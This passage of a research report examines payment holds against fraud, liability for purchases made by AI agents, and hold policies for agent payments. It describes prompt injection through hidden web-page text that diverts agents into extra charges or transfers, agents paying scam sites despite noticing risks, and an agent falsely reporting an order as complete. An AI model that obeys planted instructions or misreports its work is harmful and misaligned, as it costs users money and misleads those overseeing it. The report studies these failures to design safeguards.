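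Singapore also introduced many other measures around the same time. On October 1, 2025, two weeks before the hold, the authorities began restricting known mules' access to banking and phone services. Since December 30, courts have been able to sentence scammers to caning, and in February 2026 the country limited the number of SIM cards per person. By June, customers had put almost S$49 billion under "money locks".

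These measures explain some of the changes in the data better than the hold does. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49.1% in the first half of 2026, probably more because of work with phone companies than because of a delay at the bank. Losses to fraudsters who used fake or hacked business emails nearly tripled to S$57.3 million, a rise large enough that it could hide a fall in losses to other scams. The police mention the hold in one sentence of their 2026 brief and give no results for it.

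Fraudsters may also be avoiding the hold. The police describe a continuing trend of victims handing over cash, gold and luxury watches in person. Cash withdrawals are exempt from the 24-hour rule, so a victim could empty an account at a branch without triggering a hold. The police don't publish enough detail to show whether handovers became more common after October 2025.

### Studies that could isolate the effect

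Neither Frontier's evaluation nor the Singapore police's reports include a controlled test of a hold. Singapore's S$50,000 minimum would let researchers test one without changing the rule. Accounts with S$49,000 and S$51,000 probably belong to similar people, but only the larger ones are subject to the hold. Researchers could compare how much each group lost to scams over the following year, and make the same comparison for a period before October 2025 to check that the groups were similar.

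The study would need about 300,000 accounts on each side of the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting the hold's effect at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that one account in 2,000 would normally be hit each year by a scam large enough to trigger the hold, and that the hold prevents 30% of those scams. Even seven large banks might not have that many accounts near S$50,000, so researchers might have to include accounts much further from it, whose owners may be less alike.

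Customers could also spoil the comparison by moving money to stay below the threshold. If the people who do this are unusually careful, accounts below S$50,000 would have fewer scams for reasons unrelated to the hold. An unexpected cluster of accounts just under S$50,000 would be a warning sign. Researchers should group accounts by their balance before a scam begins, because a scam that drains an account in stages could otherwise move it into the wrong group. Even a well-run study would measure the hold's effect only for accounts near S$50,000, not for those with S$500,000.

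A bank could avoid the threshold by introducing the hold in stages, randomly choosing which customers get it in January and which in July, then comparing the two groups' losses in between. Singapore's banks lost this opportunity because they all started on the same day. If each bank chose its own date, those with the worst fraud might start first, which would make a comparison between banks unfair.

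Displacement can make a staggered study overstate how much fraud a hold prevents. Suppose each group would normally suffer 100 frauds. The hold stops ten in the first group, and criminals redirect another 20 to the second, leaving 70 frauds in the first group and 120 in the second. The difference between the groups makes it look as if the hold prevented 50 frauds, when it prevented only ten. Keeping the groups secret would make it harder for criminals to target the unprotected customers, and recording total fraud across both groups would help reveal any shift.

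Testing only suspicious payments would require far fewer customers. A bank could randomly hold half of the payments its software flags and send the rest after an ordinary warning. If the software flagged five legitimate payments for every fraud, as in Pay.UK's pilot, the bank could detect a 30% reduction in fraud with about 760 payments in each group. It would need about 9,300 per group if the ratio were 63 to one, as in the earlier base-rate example. The bank would have to follow both groups for months and include losses through other banks, because a victim may pay again elsewhere.

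To compare held payments with unheld ones, a bank would have to release some payments it suspects are fraudulent. In Britain, refunds would reduce the financial harm, but only 15% of victims in a survey for the Payment Systems Regulator said the scam had no long-term effect on them. The bank could more easily justify comparing a four-hour hold with a 24-hour one, or comparing payments just above and below the risk score at which it already starts holding them. The second comparison would require the bank to treat both groups the same in every other way. If it also phoned every customer above the cutoff, the study couldn't show whether the delay or the call had stopped the fraud.

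## Who can stop or reverse a payment made by an AI agent

The holds and reversals described so far are designed for payments that a person decides to make. When an AI agent pays, the user may have given the instruction days earlier and never seen the seller or the price. Whether anyone can stop or reverse the payment depends mainly on the payment method and on what the user approved.

### How agents pay

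Most consumer services use cards. Visa, Mastercard and American Express each have a program that gives an approved agent a token, a substitute card number for purchases on the user's behalf. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were buying from merchants' own websites in Europe, after earlier trials in controlled storefronts. More than 30 card issuers and four merchants were involved, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*.

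Payment protocols set out how an agent proves what the user asked for. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps the user's instructions in one signed record and the contents of the basket in another. The signatures can show whether someone changed the instructions on the way to the shop, but not whether the agent understood them. A protocol from Stripe and OpenAI limits each payment token to one shop and one total.

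Agents could also pay by bank transfer. In Britain, a customer can authorise a payment firm to make a series of transfers that vary in amount and timing. The UK government wants to give these firms a legal right to set up such arrangements with the customer's bank. An agent working through one of these firms could then pay without asking the user each time. After an instant transfer, the user's bank could only request a recall.

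Stablecoins leave the user with the least protection. With Coinbase's x402 protocol, a website requests payment and the agent sends a signed stablecoin payment, which settles instantly. Nobody has a right to a chargeback, and FBT Gibbons notes that most stablecoin companies step in only when a court or law enforcement asks them to.

### One purchase, step by step

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for some American subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet to require a security check for every purchase an agent makes. The steps below come mainly from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), applied to an invented $950 sofa:

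| Step | What happens | Who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user asks the agent for a gray three-seat sofa under $1,000 | The user, by cancelling the task |
| Selection | The agent chooses a shop and a sofa | The user, by rejecting the choice |
| Approval | The user sees the item, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan | The user, by refusing |
| Payment | The card network supplies a token, and the shop asks the user's bank to approve the charge | The bank, by declining |
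| Clearing and settlement | The shop submits the sale, and the banks settle | The shop, by cancelling before it submits the sale; later, the bank through a chargeback |
| Delivery | The sofa arrives, or doesn't | The user, through a return or a dispute |

The approval step gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), the wallet requires a new approval if an important detail changes afterwards. But a fingerprint proves only who approved the purchase, and a user who approves ten purchases a day may stop reading the details, just as bank customers click through familiar warnings.

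OpenAI doesn't intend to keep asking users to approve every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time. Banco Santander has already tested having an agent buy a book with a Visa credential, with no manual input from the consumer from authorization through settlement, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*.

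If a user tells an agent to buy concert tickets when the price falls below $150, the agent might buy them three weeks later at 4 a.m. The user can withdraw the instruction before then, but otherwise only the bank can stop the payment. Chargeflow reports that Visa requires such instructions to have an expiry date, so a forgotten request can't stay active forever.

The bank may also find it harder to check with the user. Online card payments often use a security system that asks for a one-time passcode when something looks unusual. An agent running in a data center looks unusual but has no phone to receive the code, so FBT Gibbons expects the payment to fail. This protects the user from bad purchases but also blocks good ones.

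### When an agent's payment counts as authorised

American law probably treats most AI agents' mistakes as authorised payments. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and many electronic transfers, a consumer who gives someone else the means to pay is liable even for payments that exceed the consumer's instructions, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Regulation Z's test of apparent authority probably leads to the same result for credit cards, because a consumer who gives an agent a card makes the agent appear to have permission to use it.

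Lawyers disagree about how clearly these rules apply to software. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, another law firm's analysis, considers the question largely settled between users and their banks, because users who hand over credentials are responsible for what the recipient does with them, whether that's a human or an AI. FBT Gibbons sees a gap in Regulation E, which doesn't address general permission without consent to each payment. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on whether an agent counts as a person under Regulation E. If an agent doesn't count as a person, a bank could still argue that the user made the payment with a tool, so settling the question may not help the user much.

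Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for a registered agent provider's actions as if the cardholder had made the payment, according to Chargeflow, which cites rule 4.1.23.10 in the edition of October 24, 2026. The rule doesn't create a procedure for disputes, and it can't take away customers' rights under Regulation Z.

Businesses have less protection. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern their payment orders. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to accept the payment, even if nobody authorised it.

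These rules, the card networks' dispute categories and Britain's 2024 power to delay suspicious transfers give different results for three kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Authorised under United States law? | Does a chargeback category fit? | Could a British bank use the 2024 power to delay a transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong item | Probably | Usually not, if the shop sent what the agent ordered | No |
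| The agent exceeds its budget | Probably | Usually not, if the shop charged the agreed price | No |
| A fraudulent seller deceives the agent | Probably | Yes, if the goods never arrive or the seller misdescribed them | Yes, with reasonable grounds for suspicion |

### The wrong item

Suppose the agent orders a two-seat sofa instead of a three-seat one, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered. The user's best hope is the shop's return policy. A "not as described" chargeback wouldn't fit, because the sofa matches the shop's description.

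Chargeflow thinks the merchant would lose such a dispute unless it showed that the order matched both its listing and the user's instructions. That seems too pessimistic, because if Visa treats the agent's actions as the cardholder's, the user is in the same position as someone who measured the room wrongly. Still, the merchant might give in to avoid the cost of contesting the dispute.

A credit-card customer who refuses delivery might have a claim under Regulation Z, which covers goods the customer hasn't accepted. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to present their complaint as a refusal to accept the goods.

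Some mistaken purchases can't be returned. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of a non-refundable flight that is within the user's budget but on the wrong date. Goodwin describes a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that their instructions implied a usable ticket. This argument is stronger against the company that provides the agent than against the airline, which sold a valid ticket.

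If the user paid by transfer in Britain, the bank couldn't use its four-day power, because an honest mistake involves no fraud or dishonesty. It could still contact the user before the ordinary deadline for paying. But the bank probably wouldn't know anything was wrong, because it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that bankers discussed this problem in November.

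### The exceeded budget

An overspend is easier to prevent than a wrong item, because software can compare the payment with a spending limit. If the agent finds a $960 sofa but forgets the $90 delivery charge, a token with a $1,000 limit will block the $1,050 payment. FBT Gibbons explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol rejects payments beyond the user's limits before the bank approves them. If the user mentioned the limit only in a chat with the agent, nobody else can enforce it. A $1,000 limit on each purchase also wouldn't stop the agent from buying two $900 sofas.

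Once the payment goes through, the user has few remedies in the United States. The agent had permission to buy a sofa, so the user is in much the same position as the parent whose teenager bought headphones instead of shoes. The shop charged the price it advertised, so the amount isn't a processing error either.

The user might instead claim that the payment was unauthorised. Banks choose the dispute category based on what the customer tells them, so this could become a fraud dispute, where the card issuer often covers the loss if the payment used an authenticated token. A user who honestly explains that the agent overspent could therefore have less chance of a refund than one who says, "I didn't authorise this". The agent's records should make it harder to maintain that the payment was unauthorised.

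British users may have a stronger case. A payment there is authorised if the payer consented in the way the payer and the bank agreed, and the bank usually bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. If a user set a £1,000 limit with the bank and a £1,050 transfer still went through, the user could argue that they never consented to it. A limit set only in the agent's instructions would be much weaker evidence.

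An agent overspending by mistake doesn't give the bank grounds to delay a payment, because a mistake isn't dishonest. Even deliberately hiding the overspend from the user probably wouldn't give the bank grounds, because the law covers dishonesty by people. The bank would need evidence of dishonesty by someone else, such as the seller.

### The fraudulent seller

If an agent pays a fake shop $700 for a sofa that never arrives, the payment was probably authorised, but the user can dispute it for non-delivery. It makes no difference that an agent chose the shop. If the shop kept the card details and used them for a second purchase, that payment would be unauthorised. A payment token limited to one shop and one total should prevent the second payment.

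A dishonest seller can also use prompt injection, for example by hiding text in a web page that instructs the agent to add a $200 warranty. If the user receives both the sofa and the warranty, a claim for missing goods would fail. The user would instead have to show that the seller had misrepresented the purchase, but might not know about the hidden text.

This is the only one of the three cases in which a British bank could use the 2024 power, and only for a transfer. Deceiving the payer's agent appears to count as the fraud or dishonesty that the power requires. The bank can then contact the user, who may be much easier to convince than a typical scam victim because they have probably never spoken to the fraudster and have no story to defend.

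It is unclear whether Britain's compulsory refund rules would apply if the bank let an AI agent's transfer through, because the rules were written for customers who were themselves deceived.

### What the card networks have promised

American Express has made the most specific promise. Its Agent Purchase Protection would cover charges that result from an agent's error, including the full price and other reasonable costs. It would apply only to American cards and registered agents, and only if American Express had received the instructions the user approved. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says the company will offer this protection "in the future", with full terms to follow.

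The user would first have to try to return the item. American Express may also reject a claim when nobody can verify what the user wanted, such as when the user asked for the "best" sofa. A claim would therefore qualify if the agent bought a two-seat sofa when the user had specified three seats, or paid $1,050 when the approved limit was $1,000. A purchase from the fake shop might not qualify, because the agent bought what the user asked for, but an ordinary dispute would cover it. Together, these claims and ordinary disputes would protect users who give precise instructions against all three mistakes.

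Visa and Mastercard promise information instead of refunds. Visa offers data to make purchases easier to track and disputes easier to manage. Its *News about the future of commerce* also mentions helping provide access to protections such as dispute resolution, but neither statement commits Visa to paying for an agent's mistake.

In April 2025, Mastercard promised users complete control over what an agent may buy and a process for clarifying transactions they don't recognise. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* adds that merchants will receive the basket's contents, the spending limit and how long the instruction is valid. It describes this information as an audit trail that may help avoid or resolve disputes. The record could help either the user or the merchant, depending on whether the agent followed its instructions.

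Companies that sell dispute services warn that none of this determines who pays when an agent misunderstands its user. They have an interest in saying so, but *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the large payment processor Worldpay, reaches the same conclusion for disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud. TinyFish found no agent-specific dispute category in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides.

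The records may also be incomplete. TinyFish points out that an order confirmation shows what the agent bought but not why it chose it. Visa requires confirmations to remain available for at least 120 days, according to Chargeflow, but customers can sometimes dispute a purchase up to 540 days after paying. If an agent books a trip ten months ahead, the confirmation could be gone before the user discovers a problem with the booking.

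Under OpenAI's wallet terms, as Chargeflow describes them, the company may share records of a purchase but doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it to. Users could still have a claim against an agent provider for breaking its contract or exceeding its authority. Goodwin considers such claims the main unresolved legal risk, since the result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

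### Britain's consultation and other regulators

On July 14, 2026, the UK government asked in question 15 of a consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. It acknowledged that the existing regulations predate AI, but didn't propose who should pay for an agent's mistake.

The UK government has already committed to replacing detailed legal requirements for customer authentication with FCA rules that focus on outcomes. This could make it easier for an agent to pay without a passcode or fingerprint each time, but it would also remove a chance for the user to refuse a payment. Changing who is liable is harder. If banks had to refund every overspend by an agent, they would need to see the user's instructions, and they might respond by blocking agents. Users would have good reason not to let agents make expensive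 purchases if they bore the loss themselves.

The consultation closed on October 6, and Chargeflow found no government response by November 16.

American officials have said more about the problem than about solutions. In September, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to shopping by AI agent and named authentication, liability and fraud as open problems. Later that month, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was too early for new laws on agents but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. In March, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had called for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to ensure that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected under Regulation E.

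The European Commission has gone furthest. Its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, would require agent providers to let consumers choose whether to confirm every purchase, some purchases or none. A consumer could, for example, require confirmation above €200. If a seller pays the provider to recommend a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen never to confirm purchases. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

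## Setting delays for payments made by AI agents

Users may struggle to recover money after an agent makes a mistake, so they have good reason to stop a bad payment before the money leaves their account. But some of the delays banks use do little when software decides what to pay.

### Which delays carry over to agents

A cooling-off period gives a person frightened by a scam caller time to hang up and reconsider. But an AI agent that reads the same web page with the same instructions a day later will probably make the same decision. Delaying an agent's payment helps only if new information arrives in the meantime, such as a bank record, the result of a check by a different AI system, or an answer from the user.

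The bank's questions can fail to expose fraud because the agent may answer them itself. If it has mistaken a fake shop for a real one, its answers will repeat that mistake and won't reveal much, so the bank has to reach the user.

| Practice | How it protects a human payer | Does it carry over to an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | The payer calms down, or notices a payment they never made | Only if the user or another check looks at the payment during the wait |
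| Warning | The payer recognises the scam | Yes, in one experiment that put the warning in the user's request |
| Questions from the bank | The answers may expose the fraud | Only if the user answers them |
| Limit on each payment | It stops a single large loss | Poorly, because an agent can easily make many small payments |
| Limit on total outflow | It caps the loss however the payer splits the money | Yes |
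| Chargeback | The payer has months to discover a problem | Yes for a dishonest seller, but usually not for the agent's own mistake |

### Waiting for new information

Agents sometimes notice a warning sign and pay anyway. For *ScamWorld* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then sent agents to them on errands such as booking a rental. The agents ran on six recent AI models, though not the strongest available. Every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step. On one rental site, for example, the $150 deposit was payable to a private individual and, according to the site, wouldn't count towards the rental.

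Agents took the harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the scam sites, depending on the model. They went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. In 45% of the failures, the agent had first mentioned a specific risk. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

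When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a site was legitimate, the models recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had fooled them during an errand. In tests with three of the models, adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request cut the rate of harmful actions by 24 percentage points, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible cut the rate of harmful actions by only 1 point.

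A bank or payment service could therefore use a hold to ask a second AI system whether the site is a scam, without also asking it to complete the errand. Wu and colleagues didn't test such a hold, and many real scams look normal until after the payment. False positives could also be a problem. Two of the models never mistook a legitimate site for a scam, but the worst did so 9% of the time. If one site in 1,000 were a scam, that error rate would produce about 90 false positives for every scam caught.

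*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) compared waiting with and without new information. In 321 simulated orders, a merchant's records disagreed because messages about the customer's payment had arrived late or not at all. Software had to decide whether to ship the goods, refund the customer, charge again or wait. A program that acted on the available records was exactly right 54.0% of the time. A program that paused before any irreversible step and read the records again did no better, at 53.5%. One that waited until the payment's outcome was certain was exactly right 85.4% of the time.

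Those programs followed fixed rules. Sharma also ran three language models on 86 of the cases. The models almost always checked for a certain outcome, although their instructions didn't name that strategy. The best model was right as often as the waiting program on the same cases, but its average loss was about twice as high.

### Wrong purchases and poor bargains

An agent can also waste money when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let agents trade the belongings of 69 employees, with a budget of $100 per employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no user approved any of them. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The agent's only information about him came from a short interview, so delaying the payment by a day wouldn't have helped unless someone had asked him about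 the purchase.

A user's approval may do less to prevent a poor price. In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model. The stronger model paid $2.45 less for the same item and got $2.68 more when selling, in markets where the median price was $12. Employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

Agents also break explicit instructions. When *ShopSimulator* (2026) tested Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model, this was its most common error in choosing a product. Software could catch some of these errors during a hold of a few seconds by comparing the basket with the user's stated price, quantity and delivery date, but it couldn't check a vague request, such as one for a "comfortable" sofa.

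Shopping is one case where waiting before the decision could help. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Requiring an agent to collect three offers or wait ten minutes before choosing would at least let it compare offers.

The businesses in that experiment also tried to manipulate agents with false credentials, false claims of popularity and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while planted instructions often diverted all of the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. Newer models have since replaced these, but the differences between them suggest that a payment limit suitable for one agent may be too high for another. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found large differences between models when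 agents negotiated for both buyers and sellers, and some agents overspent.

### Limits for many small payments

Some agents buy data or computing services for less than a cent at a time, too little to justify having a person review each payment. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) report a median payment of $0.007 and calculate that human review would cost about $1, or 143 times as much. Their data come from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments, so other agents may spend quite differently.

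A limit on total spending makes human review affordable. With a limit of $5 a day, an agent could make about 700 payments of $0.007 before a person had to review them, and one $1 review could cover them all. The limit also works when an agent splits a purchase to stay below a threshold, because it applies to the running total and doesn't depend on detecting the split. The detection software in *Agentic Commerce Bench* caught only 53% of such cases. Singapore's rule on rapid outflows relies on the same principle as the spending limit.

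A limit on the daily total also reduces losses that are hard to detect. In the benchmark, some genuine sellers charged 15% to 70% more than their quoted price. The software flagged 3% of these cases, a smaller share than the 6.5% of honest cases it flagged by mistake, because honest prices also change. With a $5 daily limit, the user would still overpay, but by no more than about $2 a day.

### Reversible payments instead of waiting

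An agent can often avoid a delay by choosing a payment that the user can reverse. Paying by card is enough if the worry is that a shop won't deliver, because the user can request a chargeback. A refundable purchase is more useful than a chargeback if the agent might choose badly. If a refundable hotel room costs $210 and a non-refundable one costs $190, the refundable room is the better choice when the chance that the user will have to cancel is more than about 10%.

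Agents need reliable information about what they can undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Their draft ratings, which no one has independently checked, disagreed with the tools' own labels in 118 of 481 comparable cases. In experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and what had changed since. Refunds have a similar limit, because refunding a plane ticket returns the fare but doesn't recover the seat if the flight has since sold out.

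A seller can also reserve the item while the buyer decides. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a design for stablecoin payments in which the seller reserves the goods or appointment and fixes the price and deadlines before the buyer's agent authorises the payment. If the agent doesn't authorise it in time, the seller releases the reservation. A user could check the purchase during that period without losing the item or the price. This works only with sellers whose systems can reserve a purchase before payment.

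### Users who approve everything

A hold that relies on the user to catch fraud is useless if the user approves every payment by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a coding assistant approve 97% of its permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

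Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had none of their own money or files at risk, and people might check a $900 payment more carefully. But real users have reported the same habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found 80 in which the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Another 31 involved requests that didn't make clear what the action would do.

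One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that sends 500 a day can be less safe than one that sends five. But an agent can't be left to decide when to ask. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found that models often made purchases that people would have wanted to approve first. A targeted check reduced this problem with far fewer interruptions than asking about every purchase.

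Better information also helps. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices, but the agent asked to send an ordinary-looking file that contained the full invoice data.

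| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, so a payment service shouldn't rely on approval alone.

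Users might also pay more attention to a plan than to a series of payments. Users of Anthropic's coding assistant rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, but only 3% of its permission requests. They probably rejected many plans over matters of taste, but they must at least have considered them. An assistant could show the month's expected bills on one screen and ask again only when a payment differs from what was shown.

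### A policy for a household assistant

Suppose an assistant pays a household's bills and buys everyday items, and its user has set these rules with a payment service:

| Payment | Longest wait | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent of $1,400 and utility bills of up to $200, to approved accounts | None | Exempt; these payments don't count towards the limits below |
| Other purchases and transfers to approved accounts, up to $250 in 24 hours and $600 in seven days | None | No confirmation needed |
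| Any payment that would exceed those limits | 24 hours | The user confirms; otherwise the service cancels the payment |
| Transfer to a new payee or account number | 24 hours | The user confirms after checking the details; otherwise the service cancels the payment |
| Second payment for the same invoice | Until the outcome of the first is certain | The service cancels the second payment if the first succeeded, and releases it if the first failed |
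| Change to a limit, exemption or approved account | 24 hours | The user confirms, then can still cancel until the full 24 hours have passed |

The user confirms with a fingerprint in the payment service's app, on a phone that the assistant can't control. A code sent by email wouldn't be enough, because the assistant reads the user's email. The app shows the amount and recipient from the payment order, since the assistant's summary might repeat the assistant's mistake. The user can release a payment immediately, because the delay is there to allow time to reach them. If a fraudster has deceived the user as well, these rules won't help much, and the bank's fraud checks still matter.

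The payment service has to apply the rules before it sends the money. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a business that pauses its agent when a $200 hotel payment gets no reply. The pause prevents new requests, but the hotel payment may still go through minutes later.

The amounts and waits are examples, and none of the experiments above tested timed holds on real household payments. The user could start with these rules and adjust them after a month. Four example payments show how the rules would work.

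In the first case, the assistant tries to pay the same invoice twice. It pays a plumber $180 on Monday, but the service's reply gets lost, so it tries again on Tuesday. The plumber's account is on the approved list and the amount is below the limits, so only the duplicate rule stops the payment. The service then finds that Monday's payment succeeded and cancels the second one without bothering the user. A 24-hour wait would only have delayed the second payment by a day.

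The rule compares invoice numbers because a cleaner might legitimately charge the same $180 every week. A similar check in Srivastava and Paul's benchmark caught 410 of 411 accidental double payments by agents. The assistant's own account of its actions is less reliable. In an example from *ClawBench* (2026), an agent reported that a food order was complete when the restaurant had never received it.

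Suppose an AI assistant gets an email asking it to pay a plumber's $900 repair bill to a new account. The payment service holds the payment and shows the user that earlier payments went to a different account. The user calls the number on an old invoice instead of replying to the email, which a fraudster may have sent, and the plumber says the account hasn't changed. If the user had pressed "confirm" without calling, the money would have gone to the new account despite the hold.

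Suppose a $1,400 rent payment is due today. The service sends it immediately if the landlord's account and the amount match the exemption. If a message this morning gave a new account for the landlord and the user doesn't answer, the service holds the payment and the household owes a $50 late fee. By the earlier formula, the hold is worthwhile if the chance that the change is fraudulent is more than about 3.4%, assuming that a hold always stops the fraud and the check costs nothing. The assistant could usually avoid the late fee by preparing the payment three days early.

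Finally, the assistant is buying a $60 vacuum filter when it reads hidden instructions on a web page to send a $400 deposit to a stranger. The service holds the transfer because the payee is new, and shows it to the user next to the original request. The user sees that the deposit is unrelated to the request and cancels the transfer. The signatures in Google's payment protocol wouldn't prevent this, because they don't cover outside text that influenced the agent before signing, as Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026).

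The policy protects the user less if the text instead persuades the assistant to make several $90 card purchases. The filter and two of these purchases would bring the day's total to $240, and the service would hold the third. The user could lose $180 that day unless the shop or card issuer refunds it. The weekly limit prevents this from happening every day for a week.

### Lost speed and missed deadlines

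Speed is one of the main reasons to use an agent, and a 24-hour wait could make the agent miss a discount or the last ticket. In Sharma's results, the program that waited lost an average of $245 per order when a payment's outcome became certain only after the shipping deadline. Waiting still did better across all orders, with an average loss of $31, compared with $128 for the program that acted on the available records.

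The household policy avoids most of this drawback by letting routine payments through immediately. For a concert ticket, the user could approve one seller and a maximum price the day before the sale. The agent could then buy at once, and the user would knowingly risk a bad purchase up to that amount. This exception would be unnecessary if the seller offered reservations.

Holding one payment also doesn't have to stop the agent's other work. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that sets aside the resources for a held action and refers the decision to a person, while the agent continues with actions that don't need approval. The household assistant could still order groceries while the $900 payment to the plumber is on hold.

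Asking the user earlier can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. Checking at chosen points along the way reduced the time per task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred it. An assistant buying a sofa could ask the user about the shortlist before filling in the order, so that a wrong choice doesn't mean starting again.

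Cancelling a payment because the user hasn't answered can also be dangerous when the payment has a deadline. For example, if the assistant cancels a $90 home insurance renewal, the home could be left uninsured. The user should exempt the insurer's account in advance, with a limit slightly above the usual premium. If the insurer's account number changes just before the deadline, neither sending nor cancelling the payment is safe, so the service should phone the user instead of waiting for a reply in the app.
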